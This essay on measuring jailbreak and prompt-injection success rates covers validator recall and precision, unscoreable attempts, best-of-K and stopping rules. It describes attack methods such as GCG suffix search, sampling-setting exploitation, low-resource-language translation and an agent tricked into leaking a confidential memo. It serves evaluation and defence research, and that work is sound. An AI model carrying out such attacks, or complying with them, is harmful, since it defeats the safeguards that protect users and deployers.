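# Reporting attack success rates as lower bounds: validator recall, calibration suites and Wilson intervals for bypass counts

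## How an automated red-teaming pipeline arrives at a bypass count

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming* traces the term to military strategy, where a "red" team challenged a defending force's plans. NIST, the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. People also use the term loosely for any kind of AI testing, but *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that red teaming is only one phase of such testing.

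Language models can now write thousands of attacks. Reading every response would be tedious, so a second program, the validator, judges which attacks worked. Researchers usually divide the number of successes by the number of attacks, or by the number of goals the attacker pursued, to get an attack success rate (ASR). How reliable this rate is depends heavily on the validator.

### From attack to tally

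*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a large pipeline of this kind at OpenAI. Its attack generator, also called GPT-Red, is a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as an email or a web page so that an AI agent will read and follow them. Each round begins with a scenario, which consists of a conversation, some files, a goal for the attacker (such as leaking private data) and one place where the attacker may write. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target model, revises it and submits a final version. The pipeline discards the trial runs. Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, such as the scenario's limits on format or length. If the attack passes, the pipeline inserts it, lets the target model continue its task and scores the result.

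In this set-up, the target model is the *target defence*. The term covers whatever the attacks try to get past, whether a filter, a guard placed in front of a model, or the model's own safety training. An *attempt* is one attack and the response to it. A *bypass* is an attempt that meets the stated success criterion, even if a program later reports otherwise. The validator is meant to determine whether an attempt was a bypass. OpenAI uses different validators for different tasks. Code checks the output when the rule is mechanical, such as never revealing a PIN. If the attacker wants harmful advice, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

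After that comes arithmetic. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the tally as

$$ASR(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, M(x_i))$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $x_i$ is the $i$-th attack, $M(x_i)$ is the target's response to it, and $E$ is the validator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The notation makes the rate a function of $E$ for good reason. Erez and colleagues ran two validators over the same responses to attacks from garak, an open-source scanner that sends stock attacks to language models. In 22 of 25 attack categories the two validators disagreed on more than 5% of responses, and in one category on 97%.

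OpenAI's results include a validator error. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 by replaying attacks that people had written for a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The automated grader reported one success, but a person inspected it and found it misgraded, so Wallace and colleagues report 100% robustness on that set. Inspecting reported successes can only lower the count, because any bypass the grader missed would be among the attempts it scored as failures.

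### What each kind of validator has to go on

Researchers also call validators judges, graders, evaluators, detectors and oracles. The names matter less than the evidence each one takes in.

The validators that need the least compute search the response for fixed strings. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gives a full example. A response counts as a jailbreak, meaning a bypass of the model's safety training, if it does not open with an error or a provider's block notice, contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases and is at least 10 characters long. Applying that rule to about 215,000 responses takes almost no compute. But the rule ignores meaning, so a reply that apologises in one of the listed phrases and then complies counts as a refusal, and a reply that declines in unlisted words counts as a bypass. Other string matchers look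 for signs of success, such as a garak detector that searches for a marker that a compliant model prints in response to a well-known jailbreak prompt. That detector misses compliance without the marker, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* treats such cases as gaps in the detector's coverage.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, supplies a language model fine-tuned to predict whether a response is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. A general toxicity classifier should not be used for this because, as Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a response can be full of toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be written in neutral prose.

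A prompted language model needs only instructions, and it can handle paraphrase and role-play that a word list would miss. But the instructions determine what counts as success. Among the judges Mu compares, JailbreakBench's gives one overall verdict. StrongReject's screens out refusals, then rates how convincing and specific the remaining answers are. JADES splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. A compliant reply with no useful content may well pass with JailbreakBench and fail with JADES. The choice of judge can also favor one kind of error over another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that JailbreakBench's developers chose their judge partly for its low rate of false alarms, knowing that it might systematically lower the success rates they reported.

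These validators typically work from text, which is mostly fine for a chatbot, where the harm lies in the text, but not for an agent that can send email or move money. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, point out that an agent's statement that it has disclosed private information does not prove a leak, and that real effects may leave no trace in the reply. They instead check the outcome with a script that inspects logs, messages and stored records after the run. In one of their tests, the attacker persuaded an office agent to fetch a confidential memo from a second agent. The script found all three protected values in the message records and confirmed that the office agent had posted them to the attacker's group. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) takes the same approach and avoids language-model judges altogether, describing them as unverifiable and unstable.

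A programmatic check detects only what its author wrote it to look for. In another of the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a coding agent refused to print a secret key but offered the key's length and part of its hash. The script searched for the key itself and recorded no success, which is correct under the stated criterion but would be wrong under a stricter one. The check also needs a record of the state before the attack. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, require that malicious content has *newly* entered a file, since otherwise the check would attribute text that was already there to the attacker.

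Some validators combine a program with a model. The one in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) extracts a single field, such as the emails an agent sent to one recipient, asks a language model a yes-or-no question about it three times, and takes the majority answer. Its scoring rule counts a check that raises an error as false, so a broken check can look the same as a failed attack. Zhou and colleagues record execution failures separately, because a timeout does not show that the target resisted the attack.

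Human reviewers can weigh text, logs and context together if they are given all three, and their labels usually serve as the standard for other kinds of validator. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In one of the datasets that Mu uses, three annotators labelled each response and a majority vote settled disagreements. The obvious way to save time and money is to have people read only the attempts that the automated validator flagged.

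### When "validator" means the guard

Software vendors sometimes use "validator" to mean part of the defence. Guardrails AI, a Python framework, calls its risk checks "validators" and combines them into guards that intercept a model's inputs and outputs. One of them, DetectJailbreak, is meant to "help detect and ward off attempts to jailbreak language models", so in a deployed product it is a target defence. But the documentation from Databricks, a data-platform company, also lists it among the scorers that developers can use for evaluation.

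Using the same component as both guard and validator would invalidate the bypass count. Attacks get past a guard when it fails to recognise them, and the same component would tend to miss those attacks again as the validator. A bad guard could therefore produce a reported count near zero. This particular component is also unsuited to validation because it tests whether the *input* contains an attempted jailbreak, and a bypass count should include only attempts that worked.

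### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical campaign, a team makes 2,100 attempts against a defended system. The validator returns no verdict on 100 of them because of errors or truncated responses; these are *unscoreable attempts*. It flags 40 of the 2,000 scored attempts as bypasses. People check all 40 *flagged attempts* and find that 36 are real bypasses, called *confirmed bypasses*, and four are false alarms. The remaining 1,960 scored attempts form the *rejected pool*, which nobody has read. We write $m$ for the number of real bypasses in this pool.

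| | Real bypass | Not a bypass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Rejected | $m$ (unknown) | 1,960 − $m$ | 1,960 |
| Total | 36 + $m$ | 1,964 − $m$ | 2,000 |

This table defines four quantities. *Precision* is the share of flagged attempts that are real bypasses, here 36/40, or 90%. *Recall*, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of real bypasses that the validator flags, or 36/(36 + $m$). The *false positive rate* is the share of non-bypasses that the validator flags, or 4/(1,964 − $m$). The *base rate*, which the team set out to learn, is the share of scored attempts that are real bypasses, or (36 + $m$)/2,000.

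Only precision is free of $m$. Trying a few values shows how much the others depend on it:

| Missed bypasses ($m$) | Recall | False positive rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.21% | 2.8% |
| 36 | 50% | 0.21% | 3.6% |
| 108 | 25% | 0.22% | 7.2% |

Every row is consistent with what the team observed. A few dozen missed bypasses would barely change the false positive rate, which is calculated over nearly 2,000 attempts, but they would lower recall sharply because the validator caught only 36 bypasses. If just one in a hundred rejected attempts were a real bypass, the validator would have missed more than a third of all bypasses. Rechecking the 40 flagged attempts, however carefully, would not reveal this.

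Overall accuracy doesn't measure how many bypasses the validator misses either. When $m$ is 36, the validator misses half the bypasses but still gives the right verdict on 1,960 of 2,000 attempts, or 98%.

A judge's precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure measured on one test may not hold on another. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a GPT-4 judge with human labels on 100 responses and found a false positive rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 13.2%. Those rates imply that 38 of the 100 were real jailbreaks, and that about 92% of the judge's flags were right. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scored 2,000 attempts of which 40 were real bypasses, it would flag about 35 of the 40 and about 94 of the other 1,960. Its precision would fall to roughly 27%, because there would be about as many real bypasses as before but some thirty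 times as many other responses it could wrongly flag.

### Chance and validator error

If the team reran its campaign with a fresh batch of attacks from the same generator, the validator would probably not flag exactly 40. A confidence interval allows for this variation by giving a range computed from the data. If the team repeated the whole campaign many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true long-run rate. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains that rate or doesn't. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval because, when counts are small, intervals from the familiar textbook formula contain the true rate less than 95% of the time.

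An interval around 40 out of 2,000 estimates the long-run rate at which this validator flags attempts from this generator. If the validator misses half of all bypasses, it will miss about half in every repetition, so more attempts will narrow the interval around the wrong bypass rate.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made 271,588 attempts. The success rate for agents using software tools was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both a programmatic check and a review by a prompted language model, which scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different pass mark could have changed the count, and the narrow interval does not account for that. It also does not account for participants choosing which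 attempts to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, about a quarter, and the rest were included in the denominator without being judged.

Erez and colleagues report a separate uncertainty band for validator error. Its half-width is the share of responses on which their validator disagreed with an independent checking model, and it reaches 33 percentage points in some attack categories. The width varied mainly with the type of attack and was similar across all three target models. Ten times as many attempts would cut the sampling uncertainty to roughly a third but would not narrow this band.

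## Fixing what counts as an attempt, a success and a missing result

A team has to define what it is counting before it can put an interval on the count, and it should do so before the run, because once it has seen the verdicts it can pick whichever definitions suit it. Details that don't look like definitions can also change the result. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran the same AI agent twice through Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 test cases that each pair a user's task with an attack. They changed only the Python interpreter's hash seed, which in this benchmark affects the order in which the agent sees its tools. Fifty-nine of the 400 verdicts changed. For some other agents, sorting the tool list backwards instead of forwards raised the attack success rate by up to 19 percentage points.

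Bounite and Iklassov treat the evaluator as a possible adversary who may want a good result and who controls the seeds, the ordering and the choice of which run to report. They propose that, before the run, the evaluator publish the claim, the planned analysis and a fingerprint of the key that will set the ordering, then reveal the key with the results. An evaluator who reports a bypass count should also publish four larger choices before the run: the success criterion, the unit, the handling of attempts without a verdict, and the stopping rule.

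### The criterion and its stand-in

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, borrow their framework from measurement theory in the social sciences. They define a threat model by a success criterion $s$, a distribution of goals that attackers might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The criterion takes a response and the harmful request behind it, and returns 1 if the response is the behaviour the team is worried about and 0 otherwise. They call $s$ an "oracle" because a team generally can't consult it during a run. If a company's policy defines the behaviour, $s$ would be an expert's ruling on whether each response breaks that policy.

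The judge $J$ (the validator) stands in for $s$. An attempt is a bypass when $s=1$ and a flagged attempt when $J=1$. The team wants to know $s$ but sees only $J$, so errors in $J$ can raise or lower the reported rate.

But nobody can measure those errors until someone has written $s$ down. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, list four things that people mean by a successful jailbreak: the response violates a policy, it isn't a refusal, it gives useful help towards a prohibited goal, or the attacker's task gets done. The choice of definition can change the count greatly. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests on each of three models. A validator that looks only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, while there were only 4 according to a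 language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

Most of the gap on Vicuna seems to come from a misunderstanding. In 31 of the 50 final responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. The phrase matcher counted these as successes, which is right if success means "did not refuse" but wrong if it means "gave harmful help". The disagreement between the two validators therefore can't show which of them is wrong.

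A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A validator could check this perfectly, but it has nothing to do with safety. A similar problem arises when the prompts are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, and found questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts in the "political activities" category, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. If the criterion is a breach of that policy, answering a harmless prompt is not a bypass, even if every jailbreak judge would flag the answer as compliance.

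Agent Security Bench counts an attack as failed if the agent never calls the attacker's tool, even if it calls no tool at all. In the cases where Bounite and Iklassov could credit a defence with lowering the success rate, between 35% and 69% of the attacks it stopped had ended with no tool call. Those attacks did fail under the benchmark's criterion, but an agent that does nothing is also useless to its owner. A team that cares about this should record separately whether the agent completed the user's task.

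### Attempts or goals

In the jailbreak literature, "attack success rate" usually means the share of *goals* achieved, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, although the phrase suggests a share of attacks. A goal is one harmful request that the attacker wants the model to fulfil. An attacker may try many times for each goal, and the rule for combining those tries can affect the reported rate more than the attack itself does.

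The main case study is a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. The study ran the search for 500 steps per request, generated one response with the final string and reported a success rate of 0.31. The other attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. It used 49 settings with eight responses each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack.

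These figures estimate different quantities. If $P$ is a goal drawn at random and $L(P)_k$ is the target's $k$-th response to it, then the one-response rate and the best-of-$K$ rate are

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr[s(L(P)_1)=1], \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr\left[\max_{k \le K} s(L(P)_k)=1\right].$$

If each try at a goal independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A method with $p = 0.01$ would therefore score about 1% when given one try per goal, but $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, on the best-of-392 measure. Real tries are often not independent, which also affects the interval the team computes. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would give GCG 392 tries too, by testing 392 of the 500 strings from its search.

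They then checked how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from the settings and how much from the number of tries. They sampled 49 responses to each of the study's 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the one-response rate stayed at around 0.2 under nearly all settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the output more random.

This can happen because the best-of-49 rate depends on how the successes are spread over prompts. Two models could each comply 20% of the time on average. If the first always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the other 80, its best-of-49 rate is 20%, the same as its one-response rate. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with every prompt, its best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. More random sampling moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. Many prompts that had seemed to have no chance of success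 gained a small one, and 49 tries were enough to produce a success.

Simply repeating a prompt can score nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from the 17-method comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting for sampling randomness. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88% on that model, with roughly 50 tries per prompt, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different judges. Many of the prompts were also harmless, so the 83% is better evidence about the metric than about how dangerous the model is.

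Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, with much more plainly harmful prompts. With a single unmodified request per goal, none of their three validators reported a success against Llama 2 7B on any of the 50 goals. After 100 tries per goal, the refusal-phrase matcher reported success on 100% of goals, a fine-tuned classifier on 80% and the language-model judge on 50%. An informal reading by hand put the rate at about 42%. Repetition clearly found real failures that a single try had missed, but it also created many more chances for validator errors. A validator that is accurate enough for counting successful attempts may therefore be too inaccurate for counting goals with at least one success. If it wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, a goal with 50 failed attempts has a 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm.

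I would not call either rate the correct one, because they measure different things. An attempt-level rate describes how often a single attack works, which a company needs to estimate how many of next month's attacks will get through. A goal-level rate describes how much a persistent attacker can achieve with a given number of tries. NIST concluded from its experiments on hijacking AI agents that testing over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. The scanner garak reports both rates. According to garak's *Reporting*, the pooled rate is the share of all responses that breach the target, while "hit@k" estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ responses to the same prompt does. With five prompts, five responses to each and one breach per prompt, the pooled rate and hit@1 are both 20%, while hit@5 is 100%.

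The two rates can't be converted into each other without more information. Suppose the hypothetical campaign's 2,100 attempts were 21 at each of 100 goals. Its 36 confirmed bypasses could all fall on different goals, for a confirmed goal-level rate of 36%, or they could all fall on just two, for a rate of 2%. The attempt-level rate is the same either way. A team that logs the goal with each attempt can report both rates.

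### Attempts without a verdict

The campaign's validator returned no verdict on 100 attempts. Software often counts such attempts as failed attacks without reporting that it has done so, which can make a server failure look like a successful defence. Bounite and Iklassov examined runs in which the model server had rejected every request, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a survey of tools for automated security testing, give a formula for the damage. Let $\eta$ be the validator's recall and $\phi$ its false positive rate. Their ratio, $\Lambda = \eta/\phi$, is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times likelier the validator is to flag a bypass than to flag a non-bypass. Now let $u_1$ be the probability that a real bypass is unscoreable and $u_0$ the same probability for a failed attack. If the software records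 unscoreable attempts as failures, the validator can flag only the bypasses that remain scoreable, so its effective recall falls to $\eta(1-u_1)$. Its effective false positive rate falls to $\phi(1-u_0)$ for the same reason. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\tilde{\Lambda} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{1-u_1}{1-u_0}.$$

When $u_1$ is larger than $u_0$, a flag is weaker evidence than it should be, and the attempts that mattered are disproportionately likely to be lost.

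Noumi and colleagues expect $u_1$ to be larger in practice. A provider's output filter tends to trigger when the model has started to write something harmful. A long, compliant answer is more likely to hit a length limit than a two-line refusal. A judge may also fail to reach a verdict on an answer that hedges while partly complying. These reasons are plausible, but Noumi and colleagues measured neither $u_1$ nor $u_0$. They describe the error rates in their examples as illustrative and have no labelled answers for the real systems they test.

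The argument doesn't apply in every case. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet refused 42% of requests to carry out penetration tests. A later audit found that all 91 "refusals" were capacity failures at the provider. There is no obvious reason why an overloaded server would fail more often on attacks that would have worked, so $u_1$ and $u_0$ should be about equal for errors like these.

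Equal rates would leave the likelihood ratio unchanged, but recording unscoreable attempts as failures would still undercount successes if any of them was a bypass. Dropping them from the denominator avoids biasing the rate if $u_1 = u_0$, but still gives too low a rate if $u_1 > u_0$. For example, suppose 24 of the campaign's 100 unscoreable attempts were bypasses, and ignore for now any that the validator missed in the rejected pool. There would be 60 bypasses in all, so $u_1$ would be 24/60, or 40%, and $u_0$ would be 76/2,040, or just under 4%. The true rate would be 60/2,100, or 2.9%, but the team would report 1.7% if it treated the missing verdicts as failures and 1.8% if it dropped them.

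Since the team doesn't know how many of the 100 were bypasses, it can report the extremes:

| Treatment of the 100 unscoreable attempts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None were bypasses | 36/2,100 | 1.7% |
| Left out | 36/2,000 | 1.8% |
| All were bypasses | 136/2,100 | 6.5% |

The middle row is right for the whole campaign only if unscoreable attempts succeeded as often as scored ones, an assumption the outer rows don't need. The outer rows show that unscoreable attempts, though less than 5% of the campaign, could nearly quadruple the confirmed rate. For a defence with a low bypass rate, the missing verdicts can therefore matter more than the recorded ones. Reading whichever of the 100 transcripts have content would probably be the most useful way to spend an afternoon on the project.

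To keep such attempts visible, Noumi and colleagues propose a procedure with three verdicts: confirmed, rejected and unscoreable. The software first saves the whole transcript. If the attempt ended in an error, a provider's block or a format the scorer can't handle, it is unscoreable. Otherwise a cheap scorer checks it and either flags or rejects it. A second judge, from a different model family, checks the flagged attempts. If the budget for that judge has run out, if it abstains, or if its verdict changes under a reworded rubric, the attempt is unscoreable. The remaining attempts get the second judge's verdict.

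This clearly improves on two verdicts, but an uncertain case can be marked unscoreable only if the first scorer flags it. If that scorer misses a subtle bypass, the attempt is counted as rejected. "Confirmed" also means only that a second program gave the same verdict, which is weaker than the human review that the hypothetical team's 36 bypasses have passed.

### Deciding whose failure it was

A third verdict helps only if the team has defined what belongs in it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, separates failures in the tested model's output from failures in the grader's. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* covers tests of capability, but the same logic applies to attack success rates. If the model under test answers in the wrong format, Inspect marks the answer incorrect and keeps it in the denominator. If the grader's answer is unreadable, Inspect marks the sample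 unscored and leaves it out. In the policy's worked example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade, so the accuracy is 1/2. If the sample with the scoring error had instead failed while the model was still working, and Inspect had been set to score the partial result as incorrect, the accuracy would have been 1/3.

Blocked responses are harder to classify. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming AI systems, has a scorer that detects refusals. According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, it counts a fully blocked response as a refusal without consulting a language model, but passes a partly blocked response to the model for scoring. Noumi and colleagues would call a provider-blocked response unscoreable. I think either can be right, depending on what the team is testing. If the target defence is a whole product, including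 its filter, an attempt fails when the filter stops the harmful text. If the target defence is the model's own safety training, the provider's filter hides the response that the team needed to see. The team should decide which rule applies before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the one that gives the better number.

It also helps to distinguish the reasons a result is missing. DefectDojo, a platform for tracking security findings, does this when it imports PyRIT's results. An "undetermined" result means a person needs to read the conversation, while an "error" covers infrastructure failures such as timeouts and rate limits.

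Retries need their own rule because Inspect can be set to rerun a sample after an error, and the rerun may include a new response from the target. If only the scoring had failed, the new response would replace one that might have been a bypass. Scoring the saved response again avoids this. Averaging across repetitions can also hide missing verdicts. With Inspect's default settings, a sample that was correct on one repetition and unscored on another is reported as correct, and the summary shows no unscored samples. The missing verdict appears only in the records of the individual repetitions.

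### When the search stops

Many attack programs are adaptive, meaning they use the target's last response to write the next attack. They usually stop once they succeed. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, for example, a "True" from the scorer ends the attack immediately (Microsoft, 2026). The resulting success rate is for the whole search, not any particular attack, and depends on the program that writes the attacks, the validator that guides it and the maximum number of tries.

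The budget therefore has to appear next to the rate. *Fair ASR* (2026) uses ASR@$B$ for the share of goals that an attack achieves within $B$ calls to the target, and plots it for every budget from 1 to $B$. The curve shows how many calls the successes took. The standard rate omits this because, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes, it counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the entire budget.

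Nguyen and colleagues show how much a budget can matter. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction. But rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one response. With at most five responses per goal for each attack, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The reversal isn't due to the number of responses alone, because they also cut rewriting from five starting points to one. They didn't repeat the runs to measure chance variation. Still, someone choosing an attack for a five-response budget from the first pair of figures alone would have picked the less successful one.

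Stopping early also distorts an attempt-level rate. Suppose there are 100 goals with a budget of 20 tries each, and the attack succeeds on every try for ten goals and never for the other 90. Without early stopping, there are 200 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 10%. With early stopping, each easy goal contributes one attempt and each impossible goal contributes 20, so there are ten successes in 1,810 attempts, or about 0.6%, even though the target is just as weak. The goal-level rate is 10% in both cases, so it is generally the better rate to report for a search that stops at its first success.

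A validator that decides when to stop the search can do more harm than one that only scores the results. If it raises a false alarm on the third of 20 tries, the search ends. A person may later correct the verdict, but the other 17 tries were never run, and one of them might have worked. Correcting false alarms after the run can thus leave the goal-level count too low. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, separates the lightweight check that stops the search from the judge that gives the official verdict. This helps with the scoring, but the judge can still score only the conversations that took place before the check stopped the search. A team can fix this by resuming the search whenever a person overturns a flag, or by using the full budget of tries on every goal.

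A team also cannot run a single attempt per goal and calculate what a longer search would have found. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that extrapolation would require the attack generator, a model of how attempts depend on one another, the judge, the stopping rule and the budget. The formula $1-(1-p)^K$ is a crude model of that dependence because it assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when an attacker learns from each refusal.

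For the hypothetical campaign, we assume the simplest rule, which is that the team fixed all 2,100 attempts in advance and ran them all, whatever the validator returned. The unit is the attempt. The main rate excludes the 100 unscoreable attempts, which are reported beside it with their bounds.

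## When a bypass count is a lower bound and when it is not

When a team reports 40 bypasses in 2,000 attempts, 40 is a lower bound on the true number only if the validator missed at least as many bypasses as it falsely reported. The validator probably missed some, which lowers the count, but false alarms raise it. The team can't tell from the count alone which error was more common.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

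Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, meaning the share of scored attempts that are real bypasses. As before, $\eta$ is the validator's recall and $\phi$ its false positive rate. The validator flags a share $\eta$ of the real bypasses, which adds $\eta\alpha$ to the reported rate. It also flags a share $\phi$ of the failed attempts, which adds $\phi(1-\alpha)$. The reported rate that a team should expect, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it, is the sum:

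$$r = \eta\alpha + \phi(1-\alpha).$$

This is lower than $\alpha$ when

$$\phi(1-\alpha) < (1-\eta)\alpha.$$

The bypass count is too low when missed bypasses outnumber false alarms.

There is a simpler way to put this. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so precision times $r$ is the share of all attempts that are correctly flagged bypasses. That share is also $\eta\alpha$, or recall times the true rate. Setting the two equal gives

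$$r = \alpha \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The bypass count therefore understates the true number of bypasses only when the validator's recall is below its precision. A validator with 60% recall and 90% precision gives two thirds of the true rate, while one with 90% recall and 60% precision gives one and a half times the true rate.

In the hypothetical campaign, four of the 40 flags were false alarms. The raw count of 40 is too low if the validator missed five or more bypasses, right if it missed four, and too high if it missed fewer. Five misses among the 1,960 rejected attempts would be only about one in 400, so an undercount seems likely, but this is a guess without a measurement of the validator's miss rate.

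Recall and precision must both describe the campaign's own data. A validator that undercounts on one target can overcount on another, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same, because precision falls as real bypasses become rarer. The two errors cancel when the true rate is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\phi}{\phi + (1-\eta)}.$$

Above $\alpha^*$ the count is too low, and below it the count is too high.

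In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) describe a program that jailbreaks chatbots over several turns of conversation, and compare its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge caught 104 of 122 violations (85% recall) and raised 15 false alarms (87% precision), so it reported 119 violations, three too few. With these error rates, $\alpha^*$ is about 39%. If 80% of a target's responses were real violations, the judge would report about 70%, which is a lower bound. If only 5% were, it would report about 13%, which is an overestimate.

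This is awkward because people mostly want lower bounds for well-defended systems, where even a small false positive rate can produce more false bypasses than real ones. In an extreme example, Noumi and colleagues suppose that a simple pattern matcher has 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate, which makes $\alpha^*$ 75%. If the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would be 33%. They also describe a tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

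Some validators overcount bypasses and others undercount them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several validators with human labels on 596 responses. HarmBench's classifier had higher recall than precision (97% against 84%), so its measured success rate would have been about 1.17 times the true rate. A small general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge had 17% recall and 94% precision, so its measured rate would have been less than a fifth of the true rate.

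*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes audits of two judges used to score attacks on agents. People read execution traces from equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures, and every error they found was a false success, where the judge credited an attack that had not produced the required effect. This suggests that the counts were too high, although the judges may have missed some successes outside the sample.

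### The same accuracy with opposite errors

A team can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether its count is too high or too low. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with two hypothetical systems, A and B. Half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected reported success rate is 46% for A and 60% for B.

These figures are enough to work out the judge's errors. Per 1,000 attempts, they are:

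| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real bypasses | 500 | 500 |
| Real bypasses flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Real bypasses missed | 120 | 50 |
| False alarms | 80 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 460 | 600 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| Precision | 83% | 75% |

The judge makes 200 errors on each system, mostly misses on A and mostly false alarms on B. The reported rate is therefore a lower bound for A but not for B, and a reader who compared the two rates would conclude that B is weaker when the systems are equally weak.

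Something similar seems to happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which both judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, the success rates on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 24% and 40% with a rule-based judge, and 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. If the ChatGPT judge was right, the rule-based count was far too low for Haiku and slightly too high for Sonnet.

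Judge errors can also depend on the attack method. Some attacks add nonsense strings to the prompt, which may make the target produce confused text that judges mistake for compliance. A team would therefore need to compare recall with precision for every combination of target and attack before calling its raw counts lower bounds.

### Counting only confirmed bypasses

Removing the false alarms is usually easier. If people read every flagged attempt and count only the real bypasses, the term $\phi(1-\alpha)$ disappears and the expected rate becomes $\eta\alpha$. Since recall $\eta$ is at most 1, the expected rate can't exceed the true rate $\alpha$.

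The campaign's confirmed rate of 1.8% of scored attempts is therefore a lower bound regardless of the validator's recall, though low recall makes the bound less informative.

Reading 40 transcripts takes little time, but a larger campaign may have too many flags to read. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had two people grade 400 flagged responses and used the results to adjust their success rates for false alarms. The flags were correct 59% of the time when the target had given one response per goal, and 54% of the time when it had given several and the judge had flagged only one. They call the adjusted rates a conservative lower bound because they did not adjust for misses.

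That bound is weaker than a count of confirmed bypasses. The precision figures are averages over several attacks and models, so an adjusted rate could be too high for a particular attack and model on which the judge was unusually bad. The figures also come from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different ones.

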